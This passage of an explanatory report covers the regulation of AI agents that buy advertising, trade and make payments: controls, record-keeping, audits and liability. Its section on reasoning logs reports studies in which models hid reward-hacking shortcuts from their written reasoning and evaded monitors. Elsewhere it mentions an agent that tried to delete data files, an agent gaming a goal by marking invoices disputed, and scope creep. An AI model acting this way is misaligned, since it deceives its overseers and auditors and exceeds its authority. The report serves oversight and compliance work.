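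The company would be in a much weaker position if the limits existed only in the agent's instructions, the agent could raise its own budget, and nobody compared the platforms' invoices with the authorisation. These inadequate controls might put the company in breach even if the agent had never overspent.

The SEC has applied the section to somewhat similar cases. In 2018 it reported on nine listed companies that had lost almost $100m in total because employees paid criminals who posed by email as executives or suppliers. It brought no charges but warned companies to consider such threats when designing their controls. A fake seller could deceive a buying agent in much the same way.

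In 2023 Charter Communications paid $25m to settle SEC charges over its share buybacks. Its board had authorised buybacks under trading plans that met the conditions of an SEC rule, but the plans Charter used let it change the amounts and timing later. The SEC found that Charter lacked reasonable controls to check whether the plans matched what the board had authorised. An AI agent that can revise its own budget after management has approved it raises a similar concern.

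The section's scope is disputed. Two SEC commissioners dissented in the Charter case, arguing that the SEC was using a rule about accounting controls to police something else. In 2024 a federal judge also read the section narrowly, ruling in a case against the software company SolarWinds that it does not cover cyber security controls in general. But paying for adverts is a financial transaction, so even a narrow reading probably covers it.

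The UK has a softer equivalent. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, its corporate governance code asks the boards of many listed companies to declare whether their material controls were effective, or explain why they have not done so. An unlisted company has neither duty. Its directors decide how much its agent may spend, and weak controls will mostly harm the company itself.

### Live purchases by agents

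AI agents now buy advertising, although the companies using them give them fairly little freedom. Fluency, an advertising software company, says that in October 2025 agents spent real money on advertising space from LG's advertising business without human intervention.

Digiday (2026), reporting on an industry conference in May, describes two purchases by the agency Butler/Till. In the first, the agency's version of Anthropic's Claude negotiated with a selling agent from PubMatic, an advertising technology company. The prices were lower than Butler/Till had expected, partly because there were fewer middlemen. In the second, Yahoo's system offered five ranked packages about as quickly as a chatbot answers a question, a task that might have taken salespeople days.

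Other companies at the conference were more cautious. Bayer caps what AI tools can spend and has people sign off on any change an agent recommends. The agency OMD expected agents to start making decisions about running campaigns later in 2026, but still wanted a person to approve those decisions. Agency executives also complained about hallucinated prices, which could cost them and their clients money.

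Bayer's Glenniss Richards said that automated tools favoured suppliers for which Bayer already had plenty of performance data, so the new suppliers her team wanted to test received no money. Bayer could have stayed within every spending cap and still learned nothing about them. A mandate for this kind of agent may therefore need to set minimum amounts as well as maximums.

The conference also held a game in which teams used agents to buy advertising on Netflix. Each team had $6,000, and the goal was to get the most views at the lowest price. The seller's agent rejected the eventual winners' first offer and asked for at least $30 per thousand views. The team then told its agent to offer $35, and the agent did so, telling the seller that this was "well above the floor".

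The team got 171,428 views. At $30 the same budget would have bought 200,000, though the seller's agent might have refused that price. The human team chose the price it offered, so a person approving the deal would presumably have accepted it. An automatic check that compared the offer with the seller's stated minimum would at least have flagged the difference.

### Two competing standards

Two groups are writing technical standards for these purchases. One launched the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) in October 2025. AdExchanger's *The Ad Context Protocol Aims To Make Sense Of Agentic Ad Demand* lists Yahoo, PubMatic and Scope3 among the protocol's six founders. The other group is IAB Tech Lab, an established standards body for digital advertising, which named its framework AAMP in February 2026. According to Digiday's *AdCP vs. IAB Tech Lab*, AdCP is meant to create new standards for agents,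 while IAB Tech Lab is adapting its existing ones.

Both deal with spending more directly than most advertising regulators do. AdCP's *Build a Governance Agent* describes a separate agent on the buyer's side that evaluates spending authority. It can check a purchase before the buying agent sends the order and again when the seller is about to carry it out. According to AdCP's technical documentation, however, the budget is committed later, when the outcome is reported, rather than at either approval.

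This could let a campaign overspend. Suppose it has £50,000 left and the buying agent requests two £30,000 purchases within a second of each other. Each fits the budget, and neither has been deducted yet. Unless the governance agent sets money aside for the first purchase, it could approve both and exceed the budget by £10,000. Ordinary software that deducted each purchase on approval would avoid this.

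AAMP has a similar requirement. *IAB Tech Lab Upgrades Open Framework for Agentic Advertising* (Winslow) reports that in version 2.3, which IAB Tech Lab released in July 2026, any process that commits money must be "deterministic and provable". The Desk (2026) adds that spending outside set value thresholds needs human approval.

According to PPC Land's *AAMP 2.3 blocks AI agents from inventing ad prices*, the same version adds a field that records where each price came from, so that a firm can stop an agent from making one up when it has no market data. Another feature removes unapproved sellers before the agent considers them and checks again just before the deal. This feature is off by default, so it protects only firms that turn it on.

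It isn't clear which standard firms will adopt, or whether they will need both. PPC Land's *AAMP and AdCP overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab COO says* lists 13 functions that both cover, including human approval before spending. The list comes from IAB Tech Lab, which has an interest in showing that its framework can do what AdCP does. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and The Trade Desk, a large ad-buying platform, were not among AdCP's founders, so a company that adopts AdCP may still need separate controls for much of its budget.

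Neither standard binds an advertiser or its suppliers unless a contract requires them to follow it. Loeb & Loeb's *Recap—When the Ad Writes Itself* recommends treating an AI agent much like a media agency, with a defined scope, budget limits and human approval before major purchases.

This is good advice, but the limits need to cover more than money. Davis+Gilbert's *Agentic AI in Advertising* (2026) warns that an agent might accept terms the brand never intended to. A £40,000 package of television adverts could be within budget but impossible to cancel, which would be a serious problem if the retailer had to recall the shoes a week later. Whether the agent's acceptance binds the retailer depends on the general law of responsibility.

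### When the buyer grades its own results

An agent that buys adverts often also reports how well they worked. Marketers at Digiday's conference complained that the platforms they buy through report on their own performance in the same way. One asked, "Can you prove it in logs?" after describing how these platforms now charge for tools that supposedly save money on bids and ask customers to trust the reported savings.

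Logs can show which adverts ran, where and at what price, so a client can check them against the invoices. But logs don't directly record what the price would have been without the tool. If a platform paid £4 and reports a saving of £1, the £5 it would otherwise have paid is its own estimate.

Sales are even harder to attribute. Suppose the shoe retailer's agent spends £50,000 and reports 1,000 sales, a cost of £50 per sale. Some customers would have bought the shoes anyway. The retailer could estimate roughly how many by switching off the adverts in some randomly chosen towns and comparing sales there with sales elsewhere. If the comparison suggests that 800 of the 1,000 would have bought without an advert, the campaign produced 200 extra sales at a cost of £250 each.

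An agent whose goal is to maximise reported sales may make this worse without any dishonesty. The easiest way to get credit for a sale is to show an advert to someone who already has the shoes in their online basket. The agent will learn to do this if nobody measures the difference, and its reported sales will rise while the retailer's profits do not. Someone other than the agent should therefore run the comparison, preferably someone whose pay doesn't depend on the advertising budget.

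Advertising regulators do not generally require such a test, but they may act if the company selling the agent misleads its customers. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on companies that market AI systems. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC's view is that a company may deceive consumers if it distorts an AI system's output to achieve objectives it hasn't disclosed.

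The proposal isn't final and mainly concerns the accuracy and objectivity that consumers expect from AI. But the same reasoning could plausibly apply to a platform that promises small businesses a neutral buying agent and then steers their money towards its own unsold advertising space without telling them. An agent that is merely bad at buying adverts would not be deceptive unless the platform had claimed it was good at it.

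## What records and audits are required?

Financial firms must keep records of the orders, payments and credit decisions that their AI systems make, usually for two to seven years. Binding rules require fewer records of who authorised a decision, and very few of how the system reached it. Firms do most of the checking themselves, because only a few rules require an outside auditor.

### The transaction, the authority and the process

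An audit trail is a set of records from which an outsider can reconstruct what the system did, under what authority and with what result. For example, if an AI agent at a fund manager reads a company's results and sells 40,000 of a client's shares, the records should show what the agent did, what authority it had to sell the shares, and the result of the sale.

- Transaction: the sale of 40,000 shares at £9.85, one second after the market opened.
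- Authority: the client's mandate, the agent's limits and the name of the person who approved the agent for live trading.
- Process: the announcement the agent read, the version of the model, its instructions, the tools it used and the checks the order passed.

Only the third record could reveal that the agent mistook a profit for a loss. The first two would show no error, because an authorised agent made an ordinary sale.

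| Rules | Transaction | Authority | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| US brokers (SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4) | Every order and trade | Evidence that a client gave the broker discretion | Nothing specific to AI, but business messages count |
| EU and UK trading (MiFID II and related rules) | Every order and trade | Who approved each material software change | Which algorithm made the decision, but not why |
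| EU and UK payments | Every payment | Proof of authentication if the payer denies authorising it | Nothing specific |
| US credit (Regulation B) | The application and the result | Nothing specific | Information the lender used, and its reasons for a refusal |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only as logged events | Nothing on single decisions | Events the system logs automatically |
| EU political adverts | The sums paid | Who the sponsor was | The targeting policy |

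The right-hand column has little in it because lawmakers wrote most of these rules for decisions made by people or fixed programs. An investigator could question the trader, or rerun the program on the same data and get the same order. A language model may give a different answer when rerun, so a firm that didn't record the process behind a decision may never be able to recover it.

### What US brokers must keep

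Rule 17a-3 lists the records a broker must make, and Rule 17a-4 sets how long it must keep them. The record of a customer's order must include the order's terms, the account, the price and the times the broker received and executed it. If the broker used its own discretion, it must note that in the record, but it doesn't have to note that an AI system exercised the discretion.

FINRA Rule 4511 requires brokers to keep the records that FINRA and SEC rules call for, and to keep FINRA records for six years if no other retention period applies.

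The SEC also regulates how brokers store these records. Brokers once had to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could alter or erase. Since the SEC amended Rule 17a-4 in 2022, they can instead use a system that keeps a time-stamped history of every change. If someone edits the sale from 40,000 shares to 4,000, the system must preserve both versions, the time of the edit and, where applicable, the identity of whoever made it. A broker would find this very hard to do if its AI agent could overwrite its own log.

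Rule 17a-4 also covers communications about the broker's business, including internal ones. An email from an AI agent to a client clearly counts. It is less clear whether the rule covers an employee's instruction to a chatbot or a message between two of the firm's AI agents. A broker would be wise to keep either if it led to a trade. Between December 2021 and September 2024, the SEC imposed more than $2bn in penalties on over 100 firms for failing to keep business messages, many of which employees had sent from personal phones.

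### What EU and UK trading firms must keep

EU and UK investment firms must keep data on all their orders and transactions for five years. RTS 6, the detailed rules on algorithmic trading, also requires high-frequency traders to record each order in a prescribed format immediately after they send it.

In these records, a firm must name the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision behind each transaction it reports to its regulator. The regulator could therefore find every trade that one AI model decided on, which would be much harder with the US order records.

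RTS 6 also requires firms to record when each material change to their trading software was made, who made it, who approved it and what changed. If a manager adds "act quickly on bad news" to an agent's instructions on Tuesday and its sales double on Wednesday, an investigator should be able to use the record to find the new instruction and the manager who added it. But a firm can't record an update by the AI's supplier if the firm doesn't know about it.

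### How long firms must keep the records

| Record | Rule | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Order records and business messages, US brokers | SEC Rule 17a-4 | Three years, the first two easily accessible |
| Ledgers and daily trade records, US brokers | SEC Rule 17a-4 | Six years, the first two easily accessible |
| FINRA records with no other period | FINRA Rule 4511 | Six years |
| Orders and transactions, EU and UK | MiFIR, the regulation that accompanies MiFID II | Five years |
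| High-frequency orders, EU and UK | RTS 6 | Five years from sending the order |
| Recorded calls and messages about trades, EU and UK | MiFID II | Five years, or seven if the regulator asks |
| Payment institutions' records, EU and UK | PSD2 and the UK regulations | Five years |
| Consumer credit applications, US | Regulation B | 25 months after the lender notifies the applicant |
| Logs of high-risk AI, EU | AI Act, from December 2027 for credit scoring | Six months |
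| Technical documents on high-risk AI, EU | AI Act, same start date | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| Adverts on very large platforms, EU | Digital Services Act | While the advert runs and for one year afterwards |
| Political adverts, EU | Regulation 2024/900 | Seven years |

No general rule sets how long an ordinary advertiser must keep records of what its agent bought, although tax and company law will require it to keep the invoices.

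Lenders can delete the process record long before anyone needs it. The AI Act's six-month minimum would allow a lender to refuse an applicant in January 2028 and delete the system's log that July. EU banks will probably keep the logs for longer, because the Act requires financial institutions to store them with the documents they keep under financial services law. Similarly, a US lender may discard an application after 25 months, but the applicant generally has five years to sue for discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

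These are minimum periods, so a firm can keep the process record for as long as the transaction record, though privacy law may limit this.

### What the guidance adds

Regulators have mostly addressed the process record through guidance. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter in its 2026 oversight report, suggests that brokers monitor prompts and outputs, which may include storing logs of both and tracking which model version the firm used and when. Firms that use AI agents may also want to consider how to track the agents' actions and decisions and monitor which systems and data they use.

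FINRA presents all of this as optional and gives no retention period for these logs. But a broker without them could struggle to show that it had supervised its AI agent, as binding rules require.

The model version is probably the most useful item on FINRA's list for its size. It takes one line in a log, and a firm that discovers a fault can use it to find every decision the faulty version made.

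The FSB's June draft has more detail. It describes firms that document an agent's key intermediate steps, and it lists three things the record may include:

- the agent's reasoning at each point where it made a decision alone
- the data and other tools it accessed
- the final outcome, including "the agent's interpretation of success".

A record of how the agent interpreted its goal is useful. Suppose a company tells an agent to clear its overdue invoices, and the agent marks 60 of them as disputed so that they leave the overdue list. The outcome looks like success, and only the record of the agent's interpretation shows that it paid nobody.

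The tool records can also show what the FSB calls scope creep. For example, an agent that needs one customer's address may search 5,000 customer files and still make the correct payment. A record of the payment alone would not show that search.

For generative AI and agents, the draft adds a history of the instructions, the model's settings and a log of its written reasoning. The history lets the firm return to an earlier version if a change goes badly. If a supplier controls these functions, the FSB suggests a contract that requires the supplier to provide timely information.

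The draft also covers records of the agents themselves. Some large international banks keep a central inventory of their AI systems in dedicated software, while some banks that use less AI rely on spreadsheets. For each agent, banks have added an identifier, the tools it can access and its guardrails. The more mature banks "certify" an agent for use within defined boundaries and record its permitted scope in the inventory.

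In the final guidance, the FSB's third practice still calls for "appropriate documentation, assessments and records of AI use", in DIGIT's summary.

IOSCO, the association of the world's securities regulators, published its supervisory toolkit on 25 May 2026. The toolkit is non-binding and covers all types of AI, including agents, over their full life, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). A speaker on the podcast *IA talks AI* says the first layer of the toolkit sets out broad themes such as governance and market risk, and the second goes into four areas, one of which is record-keeping and reporting. Investment Executive's *IOSCO takes on growing AI risk* reports that the toolkit also has metrics for tracking how firms adopt AI.

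The toolkit is for supervisors, so firms will mostly meet it as questions during an inspection. Faced with the fund manager's agent, a supervisor might reasonably ask:

- Which version of the model placed this order, and who approved that version?
- What did the agent read before it placed the order?
- Could anyone, including the agent, have changed the log since?
- How long would it take to produce the full record?

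The last question is a good test because a firm may have every record but need three weeks to assemble them from six systems.

A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* explains that IOSCO's toolkit complements national frameworks and does not replace them. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026) reports that IOSCO next planned to examine how firms handle governance, disclosure and record-keeping for AI, and ran a survey on this until 26 June.

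### Who checks the system

Trading firms under RTS 6 must assess themselves every year:

1. The firm reviews its trading algorithms and strategies, its approval process, its plans for keeping the business running and its overall compliance.
2. It stress-tests its systems with twice the highest number of messages, and twice the highest trading volume, of the previous six months.
3. Its risk management function writes a validation report with help from technical staff, and tells the compliance function about any deficiencies.
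4. Internal audit checks the report, if the firm has an internal audit function.
5. Senior management approves the report, and the firm fixes the deficiencies.

This process was designed for conventional algorithms, and the stress test in particular is a poor test of an AI agent's judgement. An agent could handle 20,000 messages a second and still misread a profit warning. The condition in step 4 also matters because a trading firm with 12 employees may have no internal auditors, so the people who check the algorithm may work closely with the people who built it.

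In the US, Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with market access to review the effectiveness of their risk controls at least once a year and document the review. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. The broker must keep the certificate for three years.

Certification gives the chief executive a personal reason to ask questions, but it can easily become a formality. Knight Capital's chief executive signed a certificate in 2012, the year of the firm's runaway orders. The SEC found that the certificate stated only that Knight had processes for complying with the rule, not that its controls complied. The omission was a drafting error that the chief executive hadn't noticed.

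Internal audit is a stronger check if the auditors did not build the system. In its draft, the FSB calls this independence essential and adds that auditors need enough skill and authority to challenge the developers. An auditor of an AI agent could pick 50 payments and try to reconstruct each one from the records. If the auditor can't work out who authorised a payment, the firm has found a gap in its records before its regulator does.

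### Outside audits, and where nobody requires them

Financial firms often buy their AI from another company, which keeps some of the evidence auditors need. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. If a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the Act requires the contract to let the firm, an auditor it appoints and the firm's regulator inspect the supplier.

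A small bank may find this right hard to use against one of the largest AI companies. GFMA, the banks' trade association, told the FSB that financial firms may lack the bargaining power to get the contract terms they need, and that suppliers know far more about their models than customers do. The FSB's draft suggests pooled audits, in which several customers share an auditor, as one option. This is probably the most realistic option for smaller firms, and it also spares the supplier from answering the same questions for each customer separately.

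An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only how a company manages its AI, so a certified supplier could still sell a model that pays a forged invoice.

Several of the regimes in this field require no independent audit of the AI system:

- RTS 6 and Rule 15c3-5 leave the annual review to the firm.
- Under the AI Act, the provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance, without an outside assessor.
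- Neither the FTC nor the ASA requires an ordinary advertiser to have its buying agent audited.

Some rules require audits. European payment providers may skip strong customer authentication for low-risk payments, but only if an auditor checks their risk model and fraud rates every year. The auditor must be external in the first year and at least every three years after that. The Digital Services Act requires a yearly independent audit of the biggest online platforms, which covers their advertising archives but not the agents that buy the adverts. In the US, outside auditors must attest to larger listed companies' controls over financial reporting, which could include the controls on a buying agent if it spends enough to affect the accounts.

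The payment audit is the most interesting of these because an outsider checks a decision-making model on a fixed schedule. Lawmakers require it only of providers that want to skip authentication on some payments. They could treat AI agents the same way, and let a firm raise its agent's limits only after an outsider has tested the agent.

### Is a model's written reasoning good evidence?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. This text can omit factors that affected the decision, so it may be an incomplete process record even though it reads like a trader's notes.

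In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that it had accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning during a training run. Taking a shortcut means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

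This could mislead an auditor. As a rough example, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a period at the start and 1,260, or 26% more, in an equal period at the end. It would have mentioned 888 of the first group and about 801 of the second. An auditor who relied on the model's reasoning would report that shortcuts had fallen by about 10%, when they had risen by 26%.

This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released. Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning, and the mentions stayed roughly constant in that run. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions. A bank could make the same mistake by training its agent to stop writing things that alarmed the compliance department.

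Models can also omit things without such a penalty. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answers in test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

Reasoning logs are still worth keeping. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one AI model to monitor another for cheating on coding tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it had access to the reasoning and 60% when it had access only to the actions. Reasoning that reveals a problem is therefore a very good lead, but a log with no sign of one is only weak evidence that the system behaved properly.

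For the same reason, it is unclear whether reasoning logs will satisfy regulators who ask for an explanation. GFMA asked the FSB whether reasoning traces, action logs and step-by-step records count as explainability for generative AI and agents. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a reasoning log alone probably isn't enough for credit decisions in the EU.

### Why logs of actions are firmer

A log of actions is better evidence because systems other than the agent can create it. When an agent sends an order, the firm's order system and the exchange each record it. The agent does not control either record, and an auditor can check one against the other.

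An agent that buys printer ink might state in its reasoning that it compared five shops and chose the cheapest. If the network log contains requests to only two shops, the agent didn't compare five, however convincing its explanation. The auditor needs both records to find the discrepancy and relies on the network log to resolve it.

This advantage disappears if the agent writes the log itself or can edit it. Tampering is plausible, since one of the agents in the life insurer's tests tried to delete data files. Logs can also miss actions taken through unmonitored channels, such as a deal the agent agreed by email.

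If a firm keeps an agent's inputs as well as a log of its actions, it can investigate by experiment why the agent acted, which the log alone doesn't show. Suppose a fund manager gives the same model the same company announcement 100 times, and the model sells the company's shares in 96 runs. The firm then rewrites one ambiguous sentence about profits and repeats the test, and the model sells in only four. That is strong evidence that the sentence's original wording caused the sale, and it doesn't depend on the model's own explanation.

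The experiment needs the same version of the model, though. AI companies often retire old versions within a couple of years, but a client may complain after four. The firm could negotiate continued access, run a model on its own computers or do the experiment soon after any suspicious trade.

### Objections to logging everything

The most serious objection to logging everything an agent reads is privacy. If a lender does this with an applicant's bank statements, including payments to a clinic, it creates a second copy that more employees can open and a hacker can steal. Careless logging would add to the data risks that FINRA lists for agents.

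European privacy law also requires firms to keep no more personal data than they need, and only for as long as they need it. A legal duty to keep an order for five years is a good reason to keep the order, but a much weaker reason to keep a clinic payment listed on a customer's March statement. A lender could log that the agent opened the statement and which figures it used, and leave the statement itself in the system that already protects it.

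Storage costs are a fairly weak objection to keeping detailed records. If an agent makes a million decisions a day and the firm keeps 200 kilobytes of text for each (about 30,000 words), the records take up 200 gigabytes a day, or 365 terabytes over five years. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for ordinary cloud storage, the full five-year archive would cost about $7,300 a month.

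The larger costs are securing the logs, searching them and paying people to read them. GFMA also points out that the big AI companies' logging systems don't work with each other. A bank with three AI suppliers may have to build its monitoring three times, and will find it harder to leave any of them. GFMA wants lighter documentation for low-risk uses, which seems right for an agent that drafts meeting notes but not for one that pays suppliers.

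Firms may also object to keeping reasoning logs because the logs could be used against them in court, though they are less likely to tell a regulator so. If an agent writes that a client "may not understand the risk" and then buys the investment anyway, the log could help the client win a lawsuit. A firm that deletes its reasoning logs after a month avoids that risk, and may be within the rules if no retention duty covers them. This is the least persuasive objection, because the firm would have learned of the problem by reading the same log entry.

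## Who is responsible when an AI agent spends wrongly?

When an AI agent spends wrongly, a regulated firm that deployed it answers to the regulator, even if another company built it. The purchase usually binds whoever used the agent, so an honest seller can keep the money. Consumer law and the contracts between the parties then largely determine who bears the loss.

### One bad booking

Suppose a UK bank offers its customers an AI agent that runs on an outside supplier's model. A customer with a family of three tells it to book a cottage for a week in August for up to £1,200. Overnight the supplier updates the model, and the new version treats the limit as £1,200 per person. The agent pays £3,000 for a cottage that the customer can't cancel. The bank had put the limit in the agent's instructions but not in its own payment system. The cottage's owner advertised it honestly and didn't know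 about the limit.

Five parties could end up paying something: the customer, the owner, the bank, the bank's senior manager and the supplier.

### The FCA's November statement

The FCA's statement *Our approach to Agentic AI* (24 November 2026) sets out what the regulator expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether the firm built the system or bought it. The firm should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs, in real time and under stress.

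The bank therefore can't satisfy the FCA by blaming the supplier's update. The FCA could ask why the bank let an untested version make payments, and why no software blocked the £3,000. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that the FCA spoke to around 140 firms in 2025 and accepts that it is a "challenge" to assess whether a supplier's AI fits a firm's risk framework. This difficulty doesn't excuse the bank, but it is a reason to limit what the agent can spend.

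The statement is guidance, but it rests partly on the Consumer Duty, binding FCA rules that require firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. An agent misreading a budget is fairly foreseeable. The customer can't sue for a breach of the Duty itself, but can complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can require the bank to pay compensation.

Other regulators besides the FCA have an interest in the booking. The CMA might act if the bank's adverts promised that the agent never exceeds a budget, and the ICO might act if the agent shared the family's details with 40 letting sites. These three regulators and Ofcom, the communications regulator, work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, covers how existing law applies to personal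 AI agents and how the four will cooperate as use grows. On 16 November they sent ministers a letter that, according to the DRCF (2026), also sets out their expectations of firms that bring such agents to market.

In June 2025, the FCA and ICO reported that firms were concerned about who is accountable when another company's AI makes automated decisions that affect customers, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

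### When a technology company needs authorisation

If the customer had used a technology company's agent instead of the bank's, their protection would depend partly on whether that company is inside the regulatory perimeter. According to Albu, the FCA warned that a company may need authorisation even if it calls itself a technology provider, and added that Parliament sets the perimeter. The table shows roughly where an agent might cross it.

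| What the agent does | Regulated activity it may involve |
|---|---|
| Explains how mortgages work | Probably none |
| Reads the customer's bank accounts through open banking | Account information service |
| Tells this customer to buy a particular fund | Investment advice |
| Introduces the customer to a lender | Credit broking |
| Starts a payment from the customer's bank account | Payment initiation service |

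A company can move down this table by adding functions to an existing product, and Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that companies may have to repeat their assessment when they do. For example, a budgeting app that only explained mortgages in January might need authorisation by June if it has started sending applications to lenders. It is less clear whether an agent provides a payment service if it just types the customer's card number into a shop's website, as the customer would.

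Carrying on a regulated activity without authorisation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Customers can generally recover money they paid under an agreement with an unauthorised adviser or credit broker, plus compensation. Payment services come under separate regulations, which have no direct equivalent of that right.

Customers can't easily tell whether the service they are using is regulated. The FCA warned that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity" (quoted in Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026).

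### What the bank's senior manager has to show

The UK's Senior Managers regime makes named individuals accountable for parts of a financial firm's business. A bank needs regulatory approval for each senior manager and must give the regulators a statement of that person's responsibilities. The regime covers banks, insurers and most investment and consumer credit firms, but has traditionally excluded payment institutions.

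Each senior manager has a duty of responsibility. To take action under it, the regulator has to prove three things:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. At the time, the manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach occurred.
3. The manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach or stop it.

One wrong booking doesn't prove the first of these, let alone the third. The manager is also judged by what was reasonable at the time, so they don't need to have predicted exactly how the agent would fail. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the regime has never required senior managers to perform every activity personally, so the bank's head of payments doesn't have to approve each cottage booking.

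The best precedent for an AI agent bought from a supplier is probably a case about an ordinary computer system. In 2018 TSB, a UK bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new platform built and run by a sister company, and many customers couldn't use their accounts properly. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had relied on the supplier's assurances that the platform was ready without making sure that TSB checked those assurances properly. A senior manager who accepts an AI company's word that a new model is "more reliable" could be making the same mistake.

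The regulators have not published a checklist of reasonable steps for an AI agent. A head of payments would probably be in a strong position with dated evidence of having:

- seen test results that included ambiguous budgets, and approved written limits on what the agent may do
- confirmed that the payment system enforces those limits
- arranged for the bank to retest the agent before using a new version of the model
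- named someone who receives alerts and has the authority to stop the agent
- followed up on complaints about earlier bookings.

Aveni, a company that sells AI to financial firms, also stresses the need for an intervention plan that covers who gets the alert, how quickly, and what they may do. It adds that harm has already happened by the time it appears in the data.

It can also be unclear which manager is responsible for the agent. If the head of payments thinks the technology department owns it, and the technology department thinks payments does, nobody may have taken any of these steps. The bank can avoid this by naming one owner before launch.

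The industry wants more detail. A&O Shearman report that no firm told the Mills Review that the accountability model should change, but that many are considering how to comply as AI becomes more autonomous. The review recommended that the FCA explain how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps. The FCA then published a collection of good and poor practice in October, but BCLP lawyer David Rundle complains that it does little to clarify what the regulator expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, Investment Week, 2026).

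A fine on the manager doesn't compensate the customer, because the money goes to the Treasury, but it gives the manager a strong reason to ask for a hard limit on the agent's spending. FCA rules stop the bank from paying the fine for the manager, so the bank can't treat it as a business expense.

### The US duty to supervise

US securities law reaches a similar result for brokers, but it does so through duties to supervise. FINRA Rule 3110 requires a broker to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance, with written procedures and a qualified person in charge of each type of business. The Securities Exchange Act also allows the SEC to penalise a firm or an individual for failing reasonably to supervise someone who breaks the securities laws.

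The Act protects a supervisor if the firm had procedures that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation, and the supervisor followed them and had no reason to think others weren't doing so. This is close to the UK's "reasonable steps" standard, but the UK requires the firm to map its senior managers' responsibilities in advance, while a US investigator may first have to establish who supervised what. In its case over Knight Capital's runaway orders, the SEC charged only the firm.

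The US rules are hard to apply to AI agents because both provisions concern the supervision of people. If an agent buys unsuitable shares for a client, there may be no employee who broke a rule, and the manager could then argue that they did not fail to supervise anyone. The firm would find that argument harder to make, because a supervisory system that ignores an agent placing half the firm's trades is difficult to call "reasonably designed".

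These duties apply to brokers. A US bank or an ordinary company with a payment agent has no identical rule.

### Why the booking binds the customer

The cottage's owner will want to keep the £3,000, and contract law mostly supports that.

If a human assistant with a £1,200 limit had booked the cottage, the customer might have argued that the assistant lacked authority. If that argument succeeded, the owner could have sued the assistant. But software has no money and nobody can sue it. The law therefore generally treats an AI agent as a tool rather than a legal agent, so contracts made through it bind the user.

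Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid just because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The uniform act also lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a machine, such as mistyping the quantity in an order, but this protection doesn't cover mistakes made by their own machines.

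The UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it, but it is a useful statement of how the rules could work. In the text and its official guide, UNCITRAL (2025) answers the question of who is bound in this order:

1. If the parties agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, for instance in a booking platform's rules, that procedure applies.
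2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose. Relevant factors include who deployed it, who controlled its settings and who benefited.
3. An unexpected result is not enough to escape attribution.

A court would probably attribute the booking to the customer, who asked for it and would get the holiday, even though the bank deployed the agent and controlled its settings. The owner could then hold the customer to the contract, but the customer would not necessarily bear the loss in the end. UNCITRAL treats these as separate questions and preserves any claim the user may have against the company that supplied the system.

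The Model Law also has an optional exception for automated actions that the user could not reasonably have expected. The other party can't rely on such an action if it knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The owner had no way to know about the £1,200 limit, so the £3,000 booking stands. If the agent had paid £30,000 for a cottage advertised at £3,000, the owner could hardly have missed the mistake.

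Courts have already struggled with "should have known" when both sides use software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, but Singapore's highest court ruled that it had no right to. The court looked at what the programmer knew and believed when writing the program. The programmer had not set out to exploit a mistake. That approach works for a program with fixed rules, but nobody writes the rule that leads a language model to offer a particular price.

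Payees sometimes have to return money that an agent spent wrongly. If an agent pays an invoice twice, the supplier normally has to return the second payment because it was never owed. UK consumers who buy goods online usually have 14 days after delivery to cancel, so a shop would probably have to take back a £3,000 washing machine that an agent bought by mistake. This right to cancel doesn't cover holiday accommodation booked for fixed dates.

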